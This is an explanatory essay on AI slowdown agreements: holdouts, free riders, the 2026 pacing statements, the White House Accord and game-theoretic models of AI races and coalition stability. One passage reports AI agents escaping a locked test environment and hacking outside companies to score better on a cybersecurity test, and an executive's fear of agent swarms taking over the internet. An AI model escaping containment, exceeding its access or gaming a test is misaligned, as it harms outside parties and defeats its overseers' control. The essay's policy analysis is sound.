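# How many actors an AI slowdown must include: new entrants, holdouts and free riding

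## What is a restraint agreement on frontier AI, and who could stay outside it?

A restraint agreement on frontier AI is any agreement to halt, cap or slow growth in the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems. A frontier actor is a company or state able to build AI models about as capable as the best in existence. As of December 2026, no group of companies or governments has concluded such an agreement, but the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported some form of slowdown that year.

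Any restraint agreement will leave some companies or states outside it. If these outsiders can build frontier models, they may catch up while the members hold back, and members who expect this may refuse to hold back at all. How much this matters depends on how many companies and states can reach the frontier, and on who controls the chips they need.

### What goes into a frontier model

The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers called model weights. To train the model, the developer feeds it text and other data, measures how far its output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages of training reward the model for completing tasks, such as writing code that runs.

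Frontier AI requires data, skilled researchers and compute (processing power, mostly from specialised chips). Developers need compute both to train a model and to run it for users. Making the chips involves several steps that only one or a few firms can perform. People who want to enforce restraint tend to look first at these chokepoints, because chips are physical objects that someone has to make and ship.

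Training a model's weights is very expensive, but copying them costs almost nothing. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer that cannot get a stronger rival's weights can still train its own model on the outputs of the rival's model. This method, called distillation, takes far less compute than training from scratch.

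Existing models have recently also become an input for building new ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An actor that obtains a strong model therefore also obtains some of the labour for building the next one.

### Halting, capping and pacing

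Restraint can take three forms. The first is a halt, which stops capability growth, usually until developers meet some condition. The best-known call for a halt came in October 2025, in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit. The letter asked for a ban on superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. The letter had over 50,000 signatories when the AI Safety Newsletter described it.

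A cap limits, for example, the compute used in a single training run, and developers can do as they like below that limit. Pacing slows capability growth without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

The choice among them affects how long members can tolerate outsiders. Catch-up time is how long an outsider needs to draw level with members that have stopped or slowed. Suppose an outsider is twelve months behind at the speed everybody was moving before the agreement, and it keeps to that speed. If the members halt, it catches up in twelve months. If they drop to half speed, it needs twenty-four. An outsider that can itself manage only half speed, perhaps because it lacks chips, would catch up in two years if the members halted, but never if they continued at half speed. This calculation is crude, since an outsider that relies on the members' published work will slow down when they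 do. But a halt clearly requires more complete membership than pacing does.

### Free riders, defectors and the kinds of outsider

A member is a state or company that a restraint agreement binds. A holdout is a state or company that could join but either stays out or joins with an exemption. Holdouts can free ride, which means benefiting from the safety that others' restraint provides without accepting the same limits. A member that breaks its own commitment is defecting, not holding out.

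Defectors and holdouts can both end up training a model that the members had agreed not to train, but the remedies differ. If a member defects, the others can point to the breach, apply whatever penalty they wrote into the agreement, or treat themselves as released from it. They may also have inspection rights that help them detect the breach. With a holdout, which has broken no promise and let in no inspectors, members can try persuasion, payment, threats or restrictions on what it can buy.

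Most free riders would do no harm. A country with no large AI developer benefits from other countries' caution without making it less effective. Outsiders that can reach the frontier are a problem because their own AI development undoes the safety they benefit from.

Rival states are the most commonly discussed outsiders. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. New companies are harder to plan for, since a firm that does not exist yet cannot sign an agreement. Its founders may be former employees of the members, with the members' know-how and investors' money to rent chips.

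A single open-weight developer can add many other actors, because anyone with the right hardware can run the models it releases, and no later agreement can recall the copies. An intelligence service or criminal group that steals a member's weights avoids the cost of training them and starts from the level that member had reached. These categories overlap, most obviously in China, where developers have released powerful models with open weights.

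### The pacing debate of 2026

For years the people calling for a slowdown were mostly academics and outside critics. Axios traces the change to a series of disclosures by the laboratories themselves. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test.

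A week later, on 28 July, staff of the leading companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support joint work with other countries on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause, and sums up the signatories' argument as a claim that no company or country can slow development alone.

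Fortune (2026) lists among the signatories Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. When the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, it had 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta, and at most 18 from all other employers combined. By the next day, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement as companies, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

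Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) recounts that on 24 July, that same week, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, argued that open models give American developers and cyber defenders more tools. He also rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open weights. A company can support both open weights and a slowdown, and OpenAI backed both texts within days. But the two aims are in tension, because every open release near the frontier adds to the number of people whose restraint an agreement would need. Anthropic did not sign Huang's letter. Three days later it published its own position, which Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, summarised as no ban on open-weight models but a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

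In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) moved the argument from tools to a plan. Amodei wrote that two developments had changed his mind: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents pursuing a goal nobody had set them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He had thought little of the 2023 pause proposals because models were then too weak to learn much about alignment from, so extra time would not have helped. Now, he argued, a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

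His plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, like that of an employee, so they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed to this step alone. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This would need government help, partly because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked the possible international deals by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Only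 the speed limit is restraint in the sense defined above, because a state could accept the other two without slowing its AI development.

Heads of other laboratories agreed publicly. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told reporters in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest". In September he called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, also said that development needed to slow. None of them proposed stopping. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed legislation that would include speed limits on self-improvement.

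### The White House Accord and the US-China channel

Neither of the two official agreements reached that September restrains capabilities. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman (president) for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia.

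The Accord consists of four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
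3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that the firms should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

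A company could meet all four commitments while improving its models as fast as it liked. The Accord still matters for restraint, because outside auditors could one day verify a limit on the pace of AI development, and because its signatories are the closest thing yet to a list of members. The six signatories include no Chinese developer. Microsoft, the French company Mistral and the American start-up Thinking Machines are also absent, although Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* notes that staff of all three had signed the July statement.

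The agreement with China is even less substantial. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this as the seventh of eight items. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) presents the Chinese version alongside the White House's, which has nearly the same wording. Like the Cold War hotlines, the channel lets each side report or ask about an accident, but it doesn't oblige either side to slow AI development.

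### "We would slow down if the others did"

The leading companies and the staff who build the models say that development should slow, but nobody has agreed to slow down. The signatories of the July statement attribute this to "intense competitive pressure". Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory example in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but both refuse.

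Calling this a prisoner's dilemma may be too pessimistic, or the companies may be less sincere than they sound. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, so a laboratory that promised to slow down if its rivals did would be tempted to break its word as soon as they complied. If the promise is honest, the laboratories are in what theorists call an assurance game, where each side prefers slowing together to racing ahead and races only for fear that the others will not slow. An agreement then needs trust and good verification, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it also needs penalties. We cannot tell from public statements which game the laboratories are in, because an actor in either position has reason to say it would slow down if others did.

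A treaty can include a minimum participation clause, under which it binds no state until a stated number or share of states has joined. This removes the risk of going first, but states may still be tempted to leave it to others to reach that number, and no world authority can compel a state to join or remain. A lasting agreement would therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

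A restraint agreement must also define who "the others" are. The Accord included six American companies. Amodei's second step would include every frontier company in the democracies, and his third would add China. An outsider with enough chips and a copied model may belong to none of these groups.

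## Does each extra competitor make restraint harder?

In most mathematical models of an AI race, each extra competitor makes the race faster or more dangerous and makes a promise to slow down harder to keep. The size of the effect varies between models, and in a few cases it reverses. The models can't predict what real companies will do, but they show which features of a race make the number of competitors matter.

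Most of them look for an equilibrium, a situation in which no player could do better by changing only its own behaviour. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma.

### A race in which carelessness buys speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that many later ones cite. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

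The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with carelessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is small next to the differences in capability between teams when μ is 10. When μ is 1, that extra point can let a careless weak team beat a careful strong one.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

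Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, there are two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The gain is εse/μ.
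- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is 1 − s, which is

1 − μ/(en)

whenever μ is below en. If μ is en or more, every team chooses complete safety.

With e = μ = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. Extra rivals reduce the harm a team can expect from its own carelessness, because that carelessness does harm only if the team wins, and a team with many rivals probably won't. They don't change how much a little more speed improves the team's chance of winning.

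Under the formula, teams can also sometimes join without adding risk. If μ = 3 and e = 0.5, up to six teams will all choose complete safety, but a seventh raises the risk to 14%. Lower enmity can offset a larger number of teams, since ten teams with an enmity of 0.5 face the same risk as five with an enmity of 1.

### When more teams lower the risk

The result can reverse if each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. A strong team expects to win without reducing safety, so only weak teams take risks. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), or complete safety if x is at least en − e + 1. The most capable team always wins, so a disaster can happen only if every team is weak.

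With e = 0.5 and μ = 10, a team in a two-team race cuts corners if its capability is below 1.5, which has a 15% chance. With five teams the cut-off is 3, which raises the chance to 30%, so each team is more likely to be careless. But the chance that every team is below the cut-off falls from about 2.3% with two teams to 0.24% with five. Even a winner below the cut-off usually takes some precautions, so the overall risk of disaster is 0.75% with two teams and 0.04% with five.

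This exception applies only when capability matters a great deal. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8. The exception also disappears if all the teams can see each other's capabilities. The leading team then sets its safety level at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With more teams, the second is likely to be closer behind, so the leader is likely to choose a lower safety level.

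The model's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 1: two teams | e = 1, μ = 1: five teams | e = 0.5, μ = 10: two teams | e = 0.5, μ = 10: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 0.75% | 0.04% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 4.9% | 11.7% |

Today's companies can test each other's released models but not internal ones, so they probably fall between the last two rows. An agreement with inspections would move them towards the last row, where extra teams always add risk. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging groups to merge would usually be the most helpful way to change the number of teams.

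### Keeping a promise in a larger group

The teams in that model choose only once, whereas companies in a restraint agreement would choose repeatedly and could punish a member that defected. A textbook calculation from the theory of repeated games shows how the number of companies affects such an agreement.

Suppose n firms share a prize worth 1 each year, so that each gets 1/n a year while they all keep their agreement. A firm that defects takes the whole prize for one year. The agreement then collapses, and competition wipes out everyone's profits from then on. Let δ be the discount factor, meaning how much a firm values a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. Keeping the agreement is worth 1/n + δ/n + δ²/n and so on, which adds up to (1/n)/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth 1. Firms therefore keep the agreement only if

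δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The discount factor has to be at least 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. As the group grows, each member's share shrinks, so it has less to lose by cheating.

The "year" in this calculation is the time a defector has before the others react, so faster detection can make up for having more firms. Suppose firms discount the future at a continuous rate of 20% a year. Two firms could then sustain restraint even if cheating stayed hidden for almost three and a half years. Five firms would have to catch it within about 13 months, and ten within about six months.

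The calculation leaves out some features of an AI race. If there is a 15% chance each year that an outsider's breakthrough ends the arrangement, the discount factor cannot exceed 0.85, and ten firms could not sustain restraint however patient they were. But the punishment for defection would be a return to a dangerous race, which may be worse than earning nothing. If so, less patient firms could also sustain restraint.

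Small groups may also be better at noticing breaches. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a broker for resource-sharing deals between AI laboratories and argues that when there are few laboratories, violations are visible and the threat of exclusion is credible. Kapelko draws on studies of diamond dealers and the Maghribi traders, two groups whose members could expect to keep doing business with each other.

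### More firms, more spending on speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of mental work. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

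In the model, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI until the market reaches a critical size, beyond which they race even though the expected value of achieving it is negative. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. A company in a crowded market could therefore sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race as hard as it can. Similarly, Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies that ask for regulation may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

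When each firm has more resources, such as computing power, AGI always arrives sooner. The extra resources also lower the risk of catastrophe if the market is below the critical size, because firms put some of them into safety, but they raise the risk if the market is above it. Limits on each firm's compute could therefore make catastrophe more likely when there are few firms. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

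An extra competitor can also help in this model if it is cautious. A government-backed project that put safety ahead of speed could improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race using illustrative numbers. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time but lowers a laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize.

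A laboratory will accept one more month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard (roughly, the accumulated risk of catastrophe) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term grows with N because each laboratory counts only its own fraction of the harm it causes. The second grows because each additional rival is another laboratory to take the prize from. In Gan's calibration, the required reduction is 5.0 percentage points for two laboratories, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. Under a common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint payoff, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough to justify the delay.

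| Laboratories | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Adding a third laboratory matters much more here than adding a fourth, because four laboratories already spend all the compute they can on research, with 5% reserved for safety.

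These percentages are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research. The model also assumes that, at a given pace, five laboratories together are no more dangerous than one. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed hazard, laboratories may slow down as their number grows. But total risk still rises from one laboratory to five in every case Gan calculated, because a catastrophe can start in more places. A slower pace at each laboratory would therefore not show that a crowded race had become safer.

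The number of competitors also affects whether one company can lead by example. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model with N laboratories, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory has without winning it. With two laboratories, this is always true. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times as much, and with five, more than fifteen times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

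A large slowdown by one of three laboratories helps somewhat. If one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

Larger groups are also more likely to contain someone reckless. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who copy whichever strategy is doing well. Unsafe developers work faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. In a short race between two developers, where the unsafe one is 1.5 times as fast, safe development leaves everyone better off if the chance of a setback is above 33%, but it becomes the norm only above 78%. Between these values, developers race unsafely even though this leaves them collectively worse off.

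Adding developers widens this range until no region remains where safety prevails without regulation. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. For example, if each developer independently had a 10% chance of cutting corners, the chance that at least one would do so would be 19% with two developers, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

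### What two firms can sustain

Even two competitors may not manage to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full stop (0) to full speed (1). A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β.

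What the firms do depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in a single number, the effective hazard:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that start level at the threshold cannot keep pacing along it forever.
- If the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms would do better by pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.
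- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Even a firm whose rival never slows down gains by pacing for a while.

For example, if g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The range between them resembles the assurance game.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races at full speed until it catches up. This adds no danger, because the risk depends only on the leading firm. If the safety threshold is close enough, the leader holds back until its rival catches up, and then both pace. Fudenberg and Koh also calculate what happens if the follower will never stop. In their example, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it paces until the follower draws level and then races, but 0.3448 if it races from the start, so it races from the start.

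Restraint is therefore possible in this model even if a follower catches up, as long as the follower then slows down. Members of an agreement could perhaps tolerate an outsider that was catching up if they had good reason to expect it to join them.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If each firm sees its rival's new models only after a delay, when the rival deploys them, either firm can race in secret and build a lead before the other responds. Pacing then survives moderately dangerous racing only if the delay is short enough, though it can survive any delay when racing is very dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in the companies could shorten the delay.

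This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that more information makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose once, so learning that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut corners. Firms that choose repeatedly can use the same information to detect cheating and respond to it. An agreement meant to last for years is more like the repeated case.

Fudenberg and Koh give no results for three or more firms. A leader with several followers would presumably need to monitor all of them and trust each one to slow down once it caught up.

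### Experiments with people and language models

There is much less experimental evidence than theory about races with more than two competitors. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play a race game and compared them with people from an earlier study. In each round, a player chooses safe development, which moves it forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front wins a prize of 100, but may lose everything, with a probability that depends on how often it chose unsafe development.

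The participants played only in pairs. They chose unsafe development 56% of the time in the first five rounds, and the best predictor of a person's next choice was the opponent's previous choice. This kind of tit for tat may be harder in a larger group, where there is no single opponent to respond to.

Only language models played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16% of the time in groups of three, 27% in groups of four and 22% in groups of five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%. Pham and colleagues do not attribute these differences to group size, because the payoffs and prompt length changed along with the number of players. They also doubt that models always follow the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only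 22% of the time. These results are very weak evidence of how companies would behave.

### Unequal players, smaller prizes and shared disasters

One of the strong assumptions behind the theoretical results is that the competitors are alike, or at least start with the same chances. Real competitors differ, and a weak one may not matter at all. In the earlier race where all the teams can see each other's capabilities, with e = 1, the risk of disaster is 40% if the leader is 0.6 ahead of the second team. Ten more teams behind the second would leave the risk at 40%, but a single new team 0.2 behind the leader would raise it to 80%. The risk in this case depends on how close the nearest rival is, so simply counting AI companies could be misleading.

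Many models also assume one large prize for whoever comes first. In Gan's milder version, a laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level. If arriving early mattered half as much, the probability of catastrophe with three laboratories would fall from 75% to 49%, slightly below the 53% for two laboratories in the original race. Reducing the advantage of being first could therefore help as much as removing a competitor.

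In Gan's most extreme case, every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, so none can get ahead. The laboratories then choose the same slow pace as they would under a common rule, no matter how many of them there are. Real companies publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

The assumption that matters most may be that everyone shares the disaster. One might expect a large enough shared danger to make competitors cautious, but Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it need not. In this two-player model, V is the value of the AI, π is the chance that it works safely, S is the share of the value that goes to the player who comes second, D is the cost of a disaster to each player, and I is the cost of deploying. The payoffs are:

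- for the leader, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower, SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers to go first once the leader's payoff exceeds the follower's. The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the player deploys when V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π). If S = 0, I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 10, players deploy once V reaches 2, even though deploying has a negative expected payoff until V reaches 12. A larger D would widen this gap without changing when players deploy.

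Other models give more hopeful results. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), as discussed by Tan, find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly suggests that adding existential and systemic risks to race games could create conditions for cooperation. Tan notes that Abraham and colleagues consider the choice before a race begins, while the cancellation result applies once a race is under way and the rival is expected to go ahead regardless.

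The disagreement is largely about whether a company that holds back prevents a disaster or merely lets someone else cause it. Holding back may well prevent it when there is only one rival, especially if that rival would slow down in response, but with ten capable rivals it is more likely that at least one would go ahead anyway. Greater danger would then deter each company less, which fits the prediction by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that firms in a crowded enough market race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off.

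## How many members can a voluntary agreement hold?

Even if companies and states would all prefer a slower race, each must decide whether to sign an agreement. Economists have mostly studied this choice for environmental treaties, which no authority can force a state to join. In their simplest models, a voluntary agreement holds only two or three members, however many countries there are. AI restraint differs from pollution control in ways that could make this limit looser or much stricter.

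### Why ten countries stop at three

An agreement is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. A self-enforcing agreement passes both tests. Economists first proposed the tests in 1983 to study price-fixing cartels, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026). In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modelled treaties that no third party can enforce and concluded that they could achieve little.

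In the standard example, ten identical countries each choose how much restraint to provide. Each unit gives every country a benefit of b. Providing q units costs a country cq²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

A country acting alone stops when one more unit would cost it as much as it gains, which happens at q = b/c. The members of a coalition of m countries count one another's benefits as well as their own, so each of them provides mb/c. Outsiders still provide b/c. Measured in units of b²/c, the payoffs are:

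- for a member, m²/2 + 10 − m
- for an outsider, m² + 9.5 − m

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

A member that leaves becomes an outsider to a coalition with one fewer member. In a coalition of three, each member gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, so no member gains by leaving. In a coalition of four, each member gets 14 but would get 15.5 by leaving. If all ten countries cooperate, each gets 50, but one that leaves gets 81.5, because it avoids almost all of its cost of 50 while its benefit from the world's restraint falls only from 100 to 82.

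In general, a country that leaves a coalition of m members gains (m − 1)(m − 3)/2, which is zero for three members and positive for any larger number. The formula does not include b, c or the total number of countries, so the limit is three whether there are ten countries or 200. Harstad (2024) derives the same limit in his survey *On International Cooperation*, and adds that a coalition of two is also stable, because a third country would be indifferent about joining. With slightly different assumptions, the limit can be four.

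A coalition of three achieves less as the number of countries grows. If only three countries matter, it achieves all the possible gains from cooperation. With five countries it achieves 45% of them, with ten 12%, and with 200 only 0.03%. If only two or three actors could build frontier AI, this kind of free riding would not by itself prevent them all from agreeing.

Many real treaties have far more than three members, which may be because they require little of them. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) reports that studies almost always find coalitions to be either small or shallow. Grabisch and colleagues describe a related finding by Pavlova and de Zeeuw that, when countries are allowed to differ from one another, large coalitions can be stable, but only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good. Dozens of states could likewise sign an AI agreement that restrains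 almost nobody, because none of them has a large AI developer.

### What happens after somebody leaves

The limit of three depends on what a country expects the others to do when it leaves. In the basic model, they stay in the agreement but restrain themselves slightly less. A farsighted country would ask whether its departure might lead others to leave too.

Suppose countries can leave a coalition but never return. A coalition of four will lose a member and shrink to three. A member of a coalition of five therefore knows that if it leaves, the remaining four will soon become three. In the ten-country example, it would then get 15.5, less than the 17.5 it gets by staying, so the coalition of five holds. Harstad gives the next stable sizes as eight, 13 and 20. With ten countries, farsighted members could therefore sustain a coalition of eight.

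Countries could also form several coalitions side by side. Nordhaus notes that ten identical countries might form five pairs. In the example above, each country would then get 18, more than the 11.5 or 15.5 they get when only three cooperate. But their combined restraint would still be only a fifth of what full cooperation would produce.

Harstad argues that getting countries to comply is probably harder than getting them to join, because members can reduce their own restraint when a country openly stays out, but if it joins and cheats, they keep their promises until they notice.

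He also shows that compliance need not be harder in larger groups. If everybody notices a breach after one period and any breach ends the agreement for good, countries comply when their discount factor is at least 0.5, whatever the number of members. In the textbook calculation for rival firms, the required discount factor rose with the number of firms because they were splitting a fixed prize. Here each additional member's restraint benefits all the others, so a country that cheats has more to lose. The weakness of this threat is that ending the agreement also hurts the members who were keeping it. They may prefer to forgive a small breach, and a country that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply.

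The number probably depends on the problem. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) found that for some problems three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation, while for others even 200 are few enough.

### When one outsider can undo everyone's restraint

In the ten-country example, each country's restraint adds to the total, so an outsider reduces the total only by its own share. AI restraint may work differently. If any capable developer could build a system that nobody can control, restraint by nine developers gives little protection against the tenth.

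Economists call something a weakest-link good if the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, treat COVID-19 control as one, because an outbreak in any country puts the others at risk.

Ordinary free riding disappears in this case, because a capable actor that stays outside the agreement destroys the safety it would have benefited from. If all the actors are alike and all want restraint, they only need to coordinate. But joining is worthwhile only if every capable actor joins, and experiments suggest that people are bad at this kind of coordination.

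In one common experiment, each player in a group picks a number from 1 to 7. If everyone picks 7, each player gets 130. A player who picks 7 gets only 10 if somebody else picks 1, whereas picking 1 guarantees 70. Caparrós and Finus report that as groups repeated the game, the average choice fell below 2 and the lowest choice quickly approached 1. They attribute this to fear of other people's mistakes. If the other players will each pick either 7 or 1, picking 7 is the better choice only if there is at least a 50% chance that all of them pick 7. A player facing one other person must therefore be at least 50% sure of that person, while a player facing seven others who choose independently must be about 91% sure of each.

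The same arithmetic applies to a restraint agreement. If each actor is 95% likely to keep to it, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them do is:

- about 90% for two actors
- 77% for five
- 60% for ten

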